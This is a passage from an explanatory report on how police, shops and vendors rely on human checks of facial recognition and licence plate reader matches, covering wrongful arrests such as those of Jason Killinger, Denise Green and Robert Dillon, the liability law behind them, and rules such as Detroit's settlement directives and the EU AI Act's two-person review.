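- In 2025, two Home Bargains stores in the Manchester area made Danielle Horan leave. A shop had reported her for stealing about £10 worth of goods that she had in fact paid for. The software had identified the right woman, so comparing the faces could not help her. Somebody needed to check the shop's accusation before adding her to the watchlist.
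- In early 2026, employees at a Sainsbury's supermarket in London told Warren Rajah to leave. The company said that the technology had not made a mistake and that its employees had approached the wrong customer. Facewatch confirmed that he was not on its watchlist.

Only the first is a false match by the software. The second resembles a wrong entry on a plate hot list, and the third happened after the review, when employees had to find the flagged person among the customers. A remote reviewer could not have caught the error in Rajah's case, because nothing was wrong with the two pictures.

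All three customers had difficulty defending themselves at the time. A passport picture was enough to end Thompson's stop in London, but a customer accused of an old theft can't easily prove innocence at the shop door, even with identification. Employees who want to avoid a confrontation may not wait for an explanation. Rajah had to send Facewatch a photograph and a copy of his passport to find out he was not on its list.

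As with the known wrongful arrests, these complaints can't show how often the reviewers fail.

### Jason Killinger and the casino's match

In September 2023, security guards at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, stopped Jason Killinger as he was leaving. The casino's system had matched him with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the property. The software reportedly showed the match as 100% certain, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, but a similarity score cannot establish identity with certainty.

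The guards called the police. Killinger was carrying the evidence the officer needed, several forms of identification that included a Nevada driver's license with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. Officer Richard Jager, who was new to the job, suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the state's motor vehicle department. He phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish his identity. Killinger spent several hours in handcuffs.

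Police in London also used fingerprints to check matches, but they usually tried to do this on the street before deciding whether to arrest anyone. In Reno, police used the arrest to get corroboration they should have had beforehand. The officer also had to assume an elaborate fraud to keep believing the match. Like the officer who stopped Kimberly Yadon in Gunnison, he acted against evidence he already had.

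According to Killinger's amended complaint, Jager took full responsibility when he testified on January 22, 2026, and said that the arrest should never have happened. He also testified that an arrest based on facial recognition required corroboration and that there was none in Killinger's case.

That is a strong argument for holding the operator responsible. Jager had time to think and a photo ID in front of him, and the suspect was accused of nothing more urgent than trespassing. A careful officer could have avoided the mistake without knowing anything about algorithms.

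But Jager also testified that it was the department's custom to accept face matches from reputable businesses as identification. He said he had made many such arrests, perhaps hundreds. The department had no policy on facial recognition, and court filings by the city's lawyers suggest that officers thought the casino's system so reliable that they asked the casino to help identify suspects. Jager consulted a supervisor when the license contradicted the match, and the supervisor told him to go ahead.

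The casino could rely on the police to check its software's match, but the police treated that match as already reliable. In late March 2026, after the casino had settled with Killinger, a federal judge allowed him to add the city to his lawsuit over its training. Jager has since attended facial recognition training and says he would not make the same decision again.

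## Who is blamed and who pays when the check fails

In the United States, people arrested on a false match can sue for compensation. The officer who accepted the match is usually the easiest to sue. The officer's city or county has more money, but it is liable only in certain circumstances. The software vendor is the hardest to sue, and plaintiffs in the best-known cases have mostly not tried to.

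### What an arrested person has to prove

Most of these suits rely on Section 1983, an 1871 federal civil rights law that lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. After a false match, plaintiffs usually claim a violation of the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. Police need probable cause to arrest someone. They can stop a car briefly on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard that still requires specific facts.

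Police can meet either standard and still be wrong. An officer who arrests an innocent person on good evidence has not broken the law. A person suing over a false match therefore has to show that the evidence was too weak at the time, not just that they were innocent.

A warrant makes the case harder to win, because an officer can usually rely on a judge's approval. The main exception is a misleading application. The Supreme Court set out the test in Franks v. Delaware (1978), and lower courts later extended it to facts that an officer leaves out:

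1. The plaintiff identifies a false statement or an omission in the application.
2. The plaintiff shows that the officer made it knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth.
3. The court corrects the application and asks whether it would still have shown probable cause.

An Ohio criminal case depends on the same test. According to NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), which summarizes a brief supporting the defendant, a face search returned photographs of several people, with a warning that the result was only a lead. The detective told the judge that police had "received an identification" from a fusion center, an office where agencies share intelligence, and did not mention the software. A defendant in such a case can ask the court to exclude the evidence, but that does little for an innocent person who has already spent months in jail.

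Even an officer who violated someone's rights may have qualified immunity. This protects officials from paying damages unless the right was "clearly established", meaning that a reasonable officer would have known from earlier court decisions that the conduct was unlawful. Few courts have ruled on face matches, so an officer can argue that the law wasn't clear enough.

Cities don't have qualified immunity, but they are not automatically liable for what their officers do. Under Monell v. Department of Social Services (1978), the plaintiff must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. A failure to train officers can count as such a policy if the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious risk.

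A written rule that a face match is only a lead helps a city in court, because its lawyers can say that the officer broke the rule, even if the department never trained anyone to follow it. The plaintiff then has to prove that officers customarily ignored the rule, or that it was too vague to prevent the arrest. This mattered in Jason Killinger's case in Reno, because the officer who arrested him described accepting casinos' face matches as his department's custom.

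### The plate that nobody read

Late on March 30, 2009, Denise Green drove her Lexus past a San Francisco patrol car equipped with a plate reader. The software misread a 3 on her plate as a 7, which produced the number of a stolen vehicle. The photograph was too dark and blurry to read, and the officers in the patrol car could not see the plate itself. One of them asked a dispatcher about the number on the screen, and the dispatcher correctly replied that it belonged to a stolen gray GMC truck.

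The officers already had a suspect in their car, so they broadcast the alert and left the stop to someone else. Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard the broadcast and pulled in behind Green. He had seen that the first characters of her plate matched the alert. At a red light he was close enough to read the rest, but he didn't, because he assumed the other officers had confirmed the match. Several officers then pointed guns at Green, made her kneel and handcuffed her. Police ran her actual plate number only afterwards.

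The trial judge ruled for the city and Kim without a trial, treating the stop as a reasonable mistake. In Green v. City and County of San Francisco (2014), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. The city did not dispute that an unconfirmed plate alert was not enough for reasonable suspicion, so the question was whether Kim could rely on a check that nobody had made. The judges held that a jury could find his conduct unreasonable, and they refused him qualified immunity at that stage. San Francisco later paid Green $495,000 to settle.

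The officers made one check, but they checked the number on the screen instead of the one on the car, so they repeated the software's mistake. The check also showed that the stolen vehicle was a truck, but nobody acted on this even though Green was driving a sedan. Either team of officers could have prevented the stop by reading her plate. When one officer both receives the alert and makes the stop, that officer is clearly responsible for reading the plate. Here, different officers did the two jobs, and each team could treat the check as the other's responsibility.

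Green's case helps later plaintiffs because the court did not automatically excuse an officer for assuming that a colleague had checked the plate. It is less useful to someone arrested after a face search, because a second look at a face is much less conclusive than reading a plate.

### An uncorroborated match and a corroborated one

Twelve years later, a federal judge in Kentucky considered an arrest that allegedly rested on a face match alone. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 after someone tried to cash a fraudulent check at a bank. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been there. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

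*Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man*, from the anonymous newsletter Uniting Now (2026), reports that the software returned both an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a man with a different name. If so, the search had matched two people to one suspect, and at least one match had to be wrong.

On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. Kilmer argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law, but the judge denied him qualified immunity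 at this stage.

This is one of the clearest judicial statements that an officer must corroborate a face match. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and can raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence. A trial judge's decision also doesn't bind other judges.

Porcha Woodruff, by contrast, lost her suit against Detroit detective LaShauntia Oliver. Police had a lineup as well as a face match. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) supported Woodruff when Oliver asked the court to rule without a trial. In August 2025 the judge granted Oliver's request, finding that Woodruff had not shown a lack of probable cause.

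The two decisions came from different courts at different stages, so they don't conflict directly. Together they suggest that the law may reward police for adding a second piece of evidence, such as a lineup, even if it depends on the first.

### Robert Dillon and the 93% match

Shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Nine months later, police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and had never visited the city. The account below comes mainly from the amended complaint that the ACLU and other lawyers filed for him in July 2026, so it gives his side. No court has ruled on the allegations.

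Officer Scott O'Connell sent a bulletin with the suspect's picture to nearby agencies. Dillon's lawyers believe the picture was a phone photograph of a computer screen playing the restaurant's surveillance video. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. James Walters, a sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran a face search and emailed O'Connell the result on December 15. In his notes, O'Connell described it as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

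The 93% was a similarity score, not the chance that Dillon was the man. According to the complaint, Walters did not say how many other candidates the search had returned or how high they scored, so O'Connell couldn't tell whether Dillon stood out from the rest.

O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had only ever passed the highway exit for Jacksonville Beach, and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He agreed to cooperate. By Dillon's account, O'Connell replied that he was "convinced" it was Dillon.

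In January, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who said she was "100%" sure about Dillon's. She had been working on the night of the incident but had not followed what happened between the man and the girl. Police never showed the photographs to the girl. O'Connell also asked for plate reader records for Dillon's two vehicles. An analyst found no record of either in the county from the day before the incident to the day after.

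The case file then has no entries for more than six months. On July 31, 2024, O'Connell applied for a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. These are the main facts that the complaint says the application omitted:

| What O'Connell knew or could see | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| The manager had called the suspect a "regular customer" | Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, which the application also left out |
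| Plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county | It gave no support to the idea that he had made the trip |
| Dillon had denied everything and described his scar | Police could have compared the scar with the video |
| The search image was poor | A poor image makes the result less reliable |
| The manager had not witnessed the whole encounter | The application said her description resembled the victim's, which suggested that she had |
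| Department policy called face search results "strictly investigative leads" | The judge could have asked what other evidence police had |

Some of these facts are weaker than others. A car can travel without passing a plate reader, and a man planning a crime might use someone else's car. The manager's remark is much harder to explain, because Dillon would have had to make a round trip of more than 600 miles repeatedly to be a regular at that restaurant. If the application had included that fact, the manager's certainty would have counted against the match, because she was certain that the man in the photograph was someone she often saw.

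The software did not prevent O'Connell from seeing any of this. Dillon's lawyers also list records O'Connell could have requested, including payment details for the suspect's order, which they believe was placed online. Such records apparently offered a way to trace the suspect without relying on his face.

Police arrested Dillon on August 26. He spent a night in jail, paid $1,500 and pledged the title to his truck to get out, then hired a defense lawyer for several thousand dollars. He could not work for about a month, during the best part of the stone crab season. Prosecutors dropped the charges on October 24, 59 days after the arrest.

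The agencies all placed the responsibility elsewhere. The deputy who came to Dillon's home told him the investigation was "all Jacksonville". The Jacksonville Beach police said the decision on a warrant belonged solely to the State Attorney's Office, although its prosecutors had to work from O'Connell's application. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered him a face match as probable cause. But his own sergeant had sent the 93% figure, allegedly without any warning about what it meant.

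### The supplier's defense

Dillon originally also sued Pinellas County Sheriff Bob Gualtieri, whose office runs a face search system called FACES. In 2022, at least 196 Florida agencies could use the system, which held more than 38.5 million images. At a false match rate of 1 in 1 million, one search of all those images would produce about 38 false matches on average.

In this case, a public agency had the role a vendor usually has. The ACLU of Florida argued in the original complaint that Pinellas controlled access to FACES and could have made training, image quality and audits conditions of using it. It alleged that Pinellas instead accepted poor images, did not require warnings on the results and did not track whether searches led to wrongful arrests. When asked whether his office audited searches for misuse, Gualtieri reportedly answered, "No, not really."

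Pinellas replied that face search results "are never 'matches'" and that officers must investigate independently. The office said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause, and that liability for that "rests solely with any officer who did so". It called the failure "a people problem", according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. Pinellas also cited an agreement that required Jacksonville Beach to send officers for training before they used the system.

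Much of this is persuasive. Nobody in Pinellas knew that the suspect was a regular customer, and no change to the software would have put that fact into O'Connell's application. But that doesn't make the officer solely liable, because more than one party can contribute to an injury. The operator of a shared database can reject an unusable image before anyone sees a name. If Pinellas had rejected this one, O'Connell might never have heard of Dillon.

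The training requirement also covered only officers who used the system. O'Connell did not run the search; a sergeant at another agency emailed him the result. A supplier can therefore train every authorized user without training the officer who decides whether to make an arrest.

No judge has said whether the Pinellas defense is right. The amended complaint no longer names Gualtieri as a defendant or says that the search ran on FACES. It refers only to a facial recognition system and notes that the Jacksonville office had access to more than one. The change may reflect doubt about which system produced the match, but Dillon's lawyers do not give a reason.

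### Who has paid

The table covers the main US cases in which the defendants or the outcome are known.

| Person | Match | Who faced the suit | Outcome by late 2026 | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Face | Detroit, its police chief and a detective | Settled in 2024 | Detroit, $300,000 |
| Randal Reid | Face | A Louisiana sheriff, a detective and others | Settled in 2025 | Sheriff's office, $200,000 |
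| Porcha Woodruff | Face | A Detroit detective | Judge ruled for the detective | Nobody |
| Jason Killinger | Face | A casino, a Reno officer and later the city | Casino settled, and the suit against the police continued | Casino, amount unknown |
| Angela Lipps | Face | Fargo and a detective | Fargo has asked for dismissal | Nobody so far |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Face | A Florence detective | Judge refused to dismiss | Nobody so far |
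| Robert Dillon | Face | Jacksonville Beach, two officers and the Jacksonville sheriff | Pending | Nobody so far |
| Denise Green | Plate | San Francisco and a sergeant | Settled after the appeal | San Francisco, $495,000 |
| The family stopped in Aurora | Plate | Aurora and its officers | Settled in 2024 | Aurora, $1.9 million |

Public bodies paid about $2.9 million in the four settlements with known amounts. Biometric Update reported that the sheriff's office that paid Reid admitted no fault. The amounts have little to do with how long police held someone. Reid spent six days in jail and received less than Green, whose stop lasted about 20 minutes.

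The officers probably paid little or nothing themselves. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, studied settlements and judgments in police civil rights cases and found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that governments paid about 99.98% of the money plaintiffs received. An officer can face years of litigation, damaging headlines and discipline, but the money normally comes from taxpayers.

The arrested person pays first and may never recover the money. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that the case cost a 38-year-old man whom Jacksonville officers wrongly pursued $45,000, more than a fifth of Reid's settlement. A court also separated him from his daughter for a time. The same sheriff's office arrested Jalil Richardson in 2026 after an "85% match" and a lineup, although he was at work in North Carolina at the time of the crime.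 He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children, according to the ACLU.

### Why vendors are seldom in court

No maker of matching software is among the defendants in the table, and none of the known payments came from one. Clearview did settle a large group of privacy suits, and in 2025 a federal judge approved a deal that gave the plaintiffs a 23% stake in the company. But those plaintiffs objected to Clearview collecting their photographs without consent, whether or not its matches were correct.

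Someone harmed by a false match could try three kinds of claim against a vendor.

In a **defective design** claim, the plaintiff argues that the vendor could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design. In Denise Green's case, a better system might have shown officers that the listed vehicle was a GMC truck and prompted them to confirm the plate because the photograph was illegible. After a face search, the plaintiff might argue that the software should have rejected a poor image or should not have displayed a similarity score that looks like a probability.

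The instruction to check every match directly helps the vendor against a failure-to-warn claim, because it is a warning. A plaintiff would have to show that the warning was too weak or never reached the people who needed it. If an alert includes the instruction "confirm the plate" and the photograph shows a different plate, the claim will probably fail. The claim is stronger if the vendor knew that lookalikes also mislead witnesses and never told its customers.

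In a negligence claim, the plaintiff argues that the vendor was careless. For example, the plaintiff might argue that the company knew its cameras kept misreading one resident's plate and had a practical way to fix the problem, but didn't use it.

All three claims face the objection that the officer caused the harm. Courts may excuse a defendant when somebody else's later act is so unexpected that it becomes the real cause of an injury, but usually not when the defendant should have foreseen that act. The vendor can argue from its instruction that the officer ignored a clear warning, but the instruction also shows that the vendor knew false matches would occur and that the outcome depended on someone catching them.

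A vendor would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen officers misusing its software by treating a lead as proof, given more than a dozen known wrongful arrests. Its better argument may be that it sold to a professional buyer. In many states, a supplier can meet its duty to warn by informing a knowledgeable intermediary, such as a police department, which then has to pass the warning on.

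A warning doesn't always excuse a bad design. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of product law that many courts consult, a manufacturer should adopt a reasonable safer design instead of merely warning about the danger. If a vendor could cheaply remove most misreads, telling officers to look for them might not be enough. This argument is promising for plaintiffs in plate reader cases but less so in face search cases, because a higher match threshold also misses real culprits, and a jury might find the vendor's compromise reasonable.

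Contract terms are a smaller obstacle than they seem, because a liability cap doesn't bind a driver who never signed the contract. Other difficulties are more serious:

- Courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, especially when a company supplies it as an online service.
- Product liability law developed mainly around physical injuries and damaged property. Someone who lost six days in jail and a job may not fit easily.
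- A private vendor is usually not acting as a government official, so Section 1983 doesn't apply to it.
- The plaintiff may not know which software police used, what threshold they set or what appeared on the screen. Dillon's lawyers apparently still could not say which system had produced his match more than two years after the search.

Plaintiffs also have financial reasons not to sue vendors. A plaintiff who wins under Section 1983 can usually recover lawyers' fees from the defendant. In a product liability case, each side normally pays its own lawyers, and the plaintiff needs expensive expert witnesses. A lawyer with clear evidence against a detective has little reason to add a harder claim against the vendor.

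The absence of vendors from these suits is therefore weak evidence that courts would protect them. Plaintiffs have rarely asked.

### The case that the human check shifts blame

The strongest theoretical case against the human check comes from researchers who study automation in many fields. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and the organization behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Much of the public account of both concentrated on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the system had made those mistakes more likely.

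Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms who has no connection with Denise Green's case, made a similar criticism of written rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expected of people with research on how people behave. He found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies assign to them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials can say a human will catch the errors.

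In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price ask what the human is there to do. A person might be there to correct errors, slow a decision down, treat people with dignity or take responsibility, and someone well placed for one of these roles can be badly placed for another. An officer who signs a warrant application can take responsibility for a face match even if the officer has no good way to tell that it is false.

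Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Vendors and departments make the choices that determine how many false matches reach the operator.
2. The operator can't reliably catch those matches.
3. The requirement to check makes the system acceptable to buyers and the public anyway.
4. When a false match gets through, everyone blames the operator.
5. The vendor and the department then have less reason to change the choices in step 1.

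Step 2 is the weak point because it holds for only some errors. People who compared faces in experiments missed many of the software's mistakes, but Roseville's dispatchers and officers apparently let none of about a thousand misread plates lead to a stop. Step 5 also needs separate evidence, because a vendor that escapes a lawsuit can still lose a customer, as Flock did in Oak Park.

### The case for blaming the officer

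O'Connell is a poor example of someone who took the blame for a machine's mistake. If Dillon's account is right, the officer had a suspect who was a regular at the restaurant and a candidate who lived 300 miles away, and he left both facts out of a sworn application. He didn't need to understand face recognition to see the contradiction. The Reno officer who disbelieved Killinger's driver's license had similarly plain evidence. Blaming the algorithm or the vendor in these cases would excuse people who could have got it right.

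Liability also gives departments a reason to pay for checks. Suppose a hypothetical department makes 200 arrests a year after face matches, and one arrest every five years is wrongful. If each wrongful arrest costs $200,000 to settle, the average cost is $40,000 a year, or $200 per arrest. At $80 an hour for a detective's time, the department could spend two and a half hours corroborating each match and break even, assuming the work prevented the wrongful arrests.

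The incentive shrinks quickly if few victims recover any money. If only one in ten does, the expected cost falls to $20 per arrest, which pays for 15 minutes of work. Woodruff received nothing, and many people may never learn that a face search led police to them. A department can also reduce its risk by adding a lineup, which costs less than a proper investigation and may satisfy a judge.

There is some evidence that lawsuits change police practice. Detroit agreed to new restrictions on face searches and lineups when it settled with Williams. The prospect of a suit apparently had not made the Jacksonville Beach police department more careful by December 2024, when it promoted O'Connell to corporal less than six weeks after prosecutors dropped the charges against Dillon. The department had not yet been sued over the arrest, and Dillon alleges that it neither investigated the arrest nor retrained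 its officers.

The choice between the two views should depend on what the operator could have done. Blame is fair if the operator knew enough to see the risk and had the time to check, the information that would have exposed the error, and the authority to stop.

| Operator | Knowledge | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connell, who sought Dillon's arrest | Policy called results leads, but he allegedly had no training on lookalikes | More than seven months | Yes, in his own file | Yes |
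| Sergeant Kim, who stopped Denise Green | He knew the stop depended on a plate alert | A wait at a red light | Yes, on the car in front of him | Yes |
| The Brookfield officers who stopped Amber Newell | They knew another department had listed the car | Probably enough for a phone call | Only from Milwaukee police | They could delay the stop but not remove the entry |
| The state examiner who picked Robert Williams | Trained in comparing faces | Unknown | Only photographs | She could reject a candidate, but did not decide on the arrest |
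| A Rite Aid employee who received a face alert | Allegedly no warning about false matches | Very little | One alert, not the hundreds elsewhere | Could ignore the alert but not correct the watchlist |

The case for holding O'Connell and Kim responsible is strong, because they had what they needed to catch the false matches. But that doesn't clear their departments. San Francisco could have made one named officer responsible for reading the plate, and Jacksonville Beach could have required a supervisor to read O'Connell's file.

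Elish's idea fits the Rite Aid employee best. The company chose the pictures, kept the faulty entries and allegedly gave little training, while the employee had to confront the customer. The idea also partly fits the state examiner. She made a mistake, but trained people often fail at that task, and she passed on a written warning that the result was not probable cause. The Brookfield officers fall in between, since they could have called first but could not have prevented the next alert.

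Most of the well-documented arrests resemble O'Connell's more than the employee's, perhaps partly because lawyers prefer cases with an obvious culprit. A careful officer who accepted a very close lookalike and a plausible lineup would be much harder to sue, so the cases that best fit the crumple zone may be the least likely to reach a court.

### Three kinds of shield

A liability shield can protect against legal judgments, financial losses or damage to a reputation, and the evidence for each is different.

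The evidence for a *legal* shield is mixed. Officers are better protected than the phrase "moral crumple zone" suggests, since they may have qualified immunity, a signed warrant or a lineup to rely on. Departments benefit from a written verification rule because it lets them present an arrest as one officer's misconduct. Vendors might benefit in the same way, but no court has ruled on that in these cases. The Pinellas response came closest to a test, but Dillon's lawyers dropped the claim before a judge could decide it.

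The evidence for a financial shield is much stronger, though the human check is not its main cause. In the settlements with known amounts, public bodies paid. Vendors' contracts usually prevent a city from recovering more than a small part of such a loss, and those terms would apply even if nobody had told officers to check the matches. Individual operators rarely pay either. Taxpayers bear the losses, as do the people police arrested, who recover some of their costs only if they win or settle a lawsuit.

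Requirements for a human check most clearly affect reputation. They let Pinellas say that its system had produced a lead and a person had misused it. But this protection is unreliable, because reporters often blame the technology anyway. Headlines called the Range Rover stop in Minnesota a camera error, although the police entry was at fault. A vendor that tells customers to check every match can still be publicly blamed for their mistakes.

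A wrong match can continue to harm the person arrested after the case ends. Dillon's mugshot stayed on a county website after prosecutors dropped the charges, until a television reporter asked for it to be removed. Copies remained on other sites, and people in Fort Myers still approach him to ask about the case.

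## Rules and designs that could make the check work

In the best-known wrongful arrests, police either skipped corroboration or treated a second look at the same face as new evidence. Detroit, where three of the known cases occurred, now has strict rules against both. Other remedies would change what reviewers see on screen or make vendors share the cost of false matches.

### Detroit's rules on face searches

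The city accepted the rules when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the agreement and the police directives that Detroit promised to enforce. They affect almost every step between a search and an arrest:

1. Detectives may request a search only for a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion.
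2. Examiners must reject an unsuitable image. If they find a lead, a second examiner and a supervisor must approve it.
3. Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the face match points to the suspect.
4. Only a witness who saw the culprit in person may view the lineup, and the officer who runs it must not know which person is the suspect.
5. Before an arrest or a warrant request, detectives need independent evidence beyond the match and the lineup, and written approval from two commanding officers.

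The limit on crimes would have prevented Williams's arrest, because detectives could not have requested a search to investigate the theft of watches from a store. Porcha Woodruff's case involved a carjacking, so police could still have run the search, but they would have needed other evidence against her before showing her photograph to a witness.

Witnesses now see the photographs one at a time. The ACLU (2024) explains that a witness who sees them all together may choose whoever looks most like the culprit. But officers must also avoid fillers who closely resemble the suspect, so after a face search an innocent suspect may be the only person in the lineup who looks much like the culprit. The directive bars officers from using the image the search returned, but another photograph of the suspect will show the same resemblance. Requiring other evidence first should make such lineups rarer,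 but it doesn't make them more reliable.

Detectives also get more information about each lead. The examiner's report must describe any flaws in the probe image, give the date of the candidate's photograph and list any other photographs of that person in the database. Detectives can then ask why a newer photograph did not come up. They must attach the report to any warrant request, which makes it harder to describe a face search only as "a credible source". Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that police and prosecutors must also tell defense attorneys when they use facial recognition as evidence.

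The settlement required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face searches between February 2017 and August 2023. If auditors found a case in which the only evidence was a match, or a match and a lineup, police had to notify the prosecutor. Such an audit could uncover cases that never became lawsuits. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, said in ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* that people charged on this kind of evidence often face strong pressure to plead guilty. An innocent person who pleaded guilty would be missing from the lists of known wrongful arrests.

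It will take years to show that the rules work. Detroit's three known wrongful arrests took place over about four years. At that rate, there would be about a 15% chance of going two and a half years without another wrongful arrest, even if the rules had no effect. The rules also reduce the number of searches, so wrongful arrests should fall even if each search is no safer.

The rules mostly burden detectives and supervisors, who have to do extra work. They also hurt some crime victims. If the only evidence in a robbery is a face match and a witness who picks the same man, police can't arrest him, even if he did it.

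Many departments have broken their own lead-only rules, so enforcement matters. Detroit treats a violation of its facial recognition directive as major misconduct, and the penalty is dismissal. Until June 2028, the court can enforce the settlement and the city can't weaken the new protections.

### State laws

Several states have put a version of the lead-only rule into law. Under Washington's 2020 law, a face match can't be the sole basis for probable cause, but police could still combine it with a witness's identification from a lineup built on that match. Police there must also tell defendants before trial that they used facial recognition.

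Maryland's 2024 law has stronger wording, requiring additional evidence that police obtained independently, but its effect depends on whether courts treat a lineup based on the match as independent. The ACLU of Maryland argued in a letter to the state police about their facial recognition policy that general warnings don't prevent wrongful arrests. It wrote that in most known cases, police had received such a warning and arrested an innocent person anyway.

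In 2022, Virginia barred police from using a face match to establish probable cause in a warrant application, so they must find other evidence. But a judge who never learns about the search can't ask whether it influenced the witness, a question that Detroit's attached report makes possible. Virginia also requires software with at least 98% "true positives" in NIST testing. Like the accuracy figures that vendors advertise, that rate is a poor measure of the risk to an innocent person.

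Disclosure to defendants requires little of police, but it usually comes after the arrest, so its main preventive effect is indirect. People who learn that a face search led to their arrest are more likely to sue, and a department that expects lawsuits has more reason to corroborate matches before making arrests.

### The European Union's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes live face cameras and searches of recorded images. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

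The benefit depends on how often the two reviewers make the same mistake. Let m be the chance that one reviewer accepts a false match, and r the correlation between the two reviewers' mistakes:

**Chance that both accept a false match = m² + r × m(1 − m)**

In one of the face experiments, people accepted about 28% of the software's errors. If two such reviewers made unrelated mistakes (r = 0), only about 8% of the errors would get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, the figure would rise to 18%. If they always made the same mistakes, it would stay at 28% and the second reviewer would catch no additional errors.

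Reviewers who confer are likely to share mistakes, as the two-person crews in the flight experiments apparently did, so the word "separately" in Article 14 is important. However, neither the article nor Detroit's directive requires that the second reviewer not know the first one's answer.

If two reviewers must both accept a match, they will also reject more true matches than one reviewer would. If each accepts 90% of true matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 81%. The employer pays for the second reviewer, and victims lose some correct leads.

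The rule does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt agencies that can arrest or deport people while still requiring two reviewers at a supermarket. Police remain subject to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which prohibits decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on an after-the-fact face search. The word "solely" leaves the same gap as in Washington.

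The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for these systems until December 2, 2027, so none of this applies yet. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A shop could therefore install cameras in November 2027 and stay outside the rule as long as it didn't significantly change the system's design. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards.

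Article 14 also names automation bias and requires vendors to supply their systems in a way that lets reviewers "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the output. In the flight experiments, awareness helped the crews somewhat but did not eliminate the bias.

Compliance is also difficult to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) uses effective human oversight as its key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess. An inspector can see that two people signed a form, but not whether either of them looked carefully at the faces.

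### Review that doesn't start with the software's answer

A face search could be set up so that reviewers form their own opinion first. One possible procedure has four steps:

1. The reviewer studies the probe and writes down its distinctive features and flaws.
2. The software shows a short list of candidates in random order, without scores or ranks.
3. The reviewer records a decision on each face, with "none of these" as a normal answer.
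4. A second reviewer repeats the process without seeing those decisions, and a candidate goes to the detective only if both accept the same face.

The best evidence for shuffling the list comes from fingerprints. In 2012, Itiel Dror, a psychologist who studies bias in forensic work, and his colleagues gave 23 fingerprint examiners thousands of candidate lists during their normal casework and varied the position of the true match. False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, even when the right print appeared further down. The evidence for hiding scores is weaker, because showing them made little difference to accuracy in most of the face experiments.

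Hiding the ranks also removes useful information, because good software usually puts the right person first if they are in the database. With 50 shuffled candidates, reviewers would waste a lot of time on faces that the software ranked low for good reason. A shuffled list of six or eight would waste much less time.

Having reviewers judge a match before they see the software's answer won't help much if they can switch to that answer afterwards, as some people did in the face experiments. Reviewers should at least need new evidence to reverse a rejection.

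Planting known false matches would show how well these measures work. A supervisor could take photographs of volunteers who are not in the database, run ordinary searches and mix the results into the reviewers' work. Every candidate in those results is wrong, so reviewers should reject them all. The supervisor would remove the planted cases before they reached a detective. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-ray screens to test whether staff notice them.

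The share of planted lists that reviewers reject is their catch rate, which almost no department knows. If reviewers rejected 70 of 100 planted lists, their true rate would probably be between 60% and 78%. If they rejected 7 of 10, it could be between about 40% and 89%. A small department would need years to collect enough tests, so a state laboratory could run them for many departments and pay for the staff time. The tests would also show which reviewers are good at comparing faces.

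### Better plate alerts

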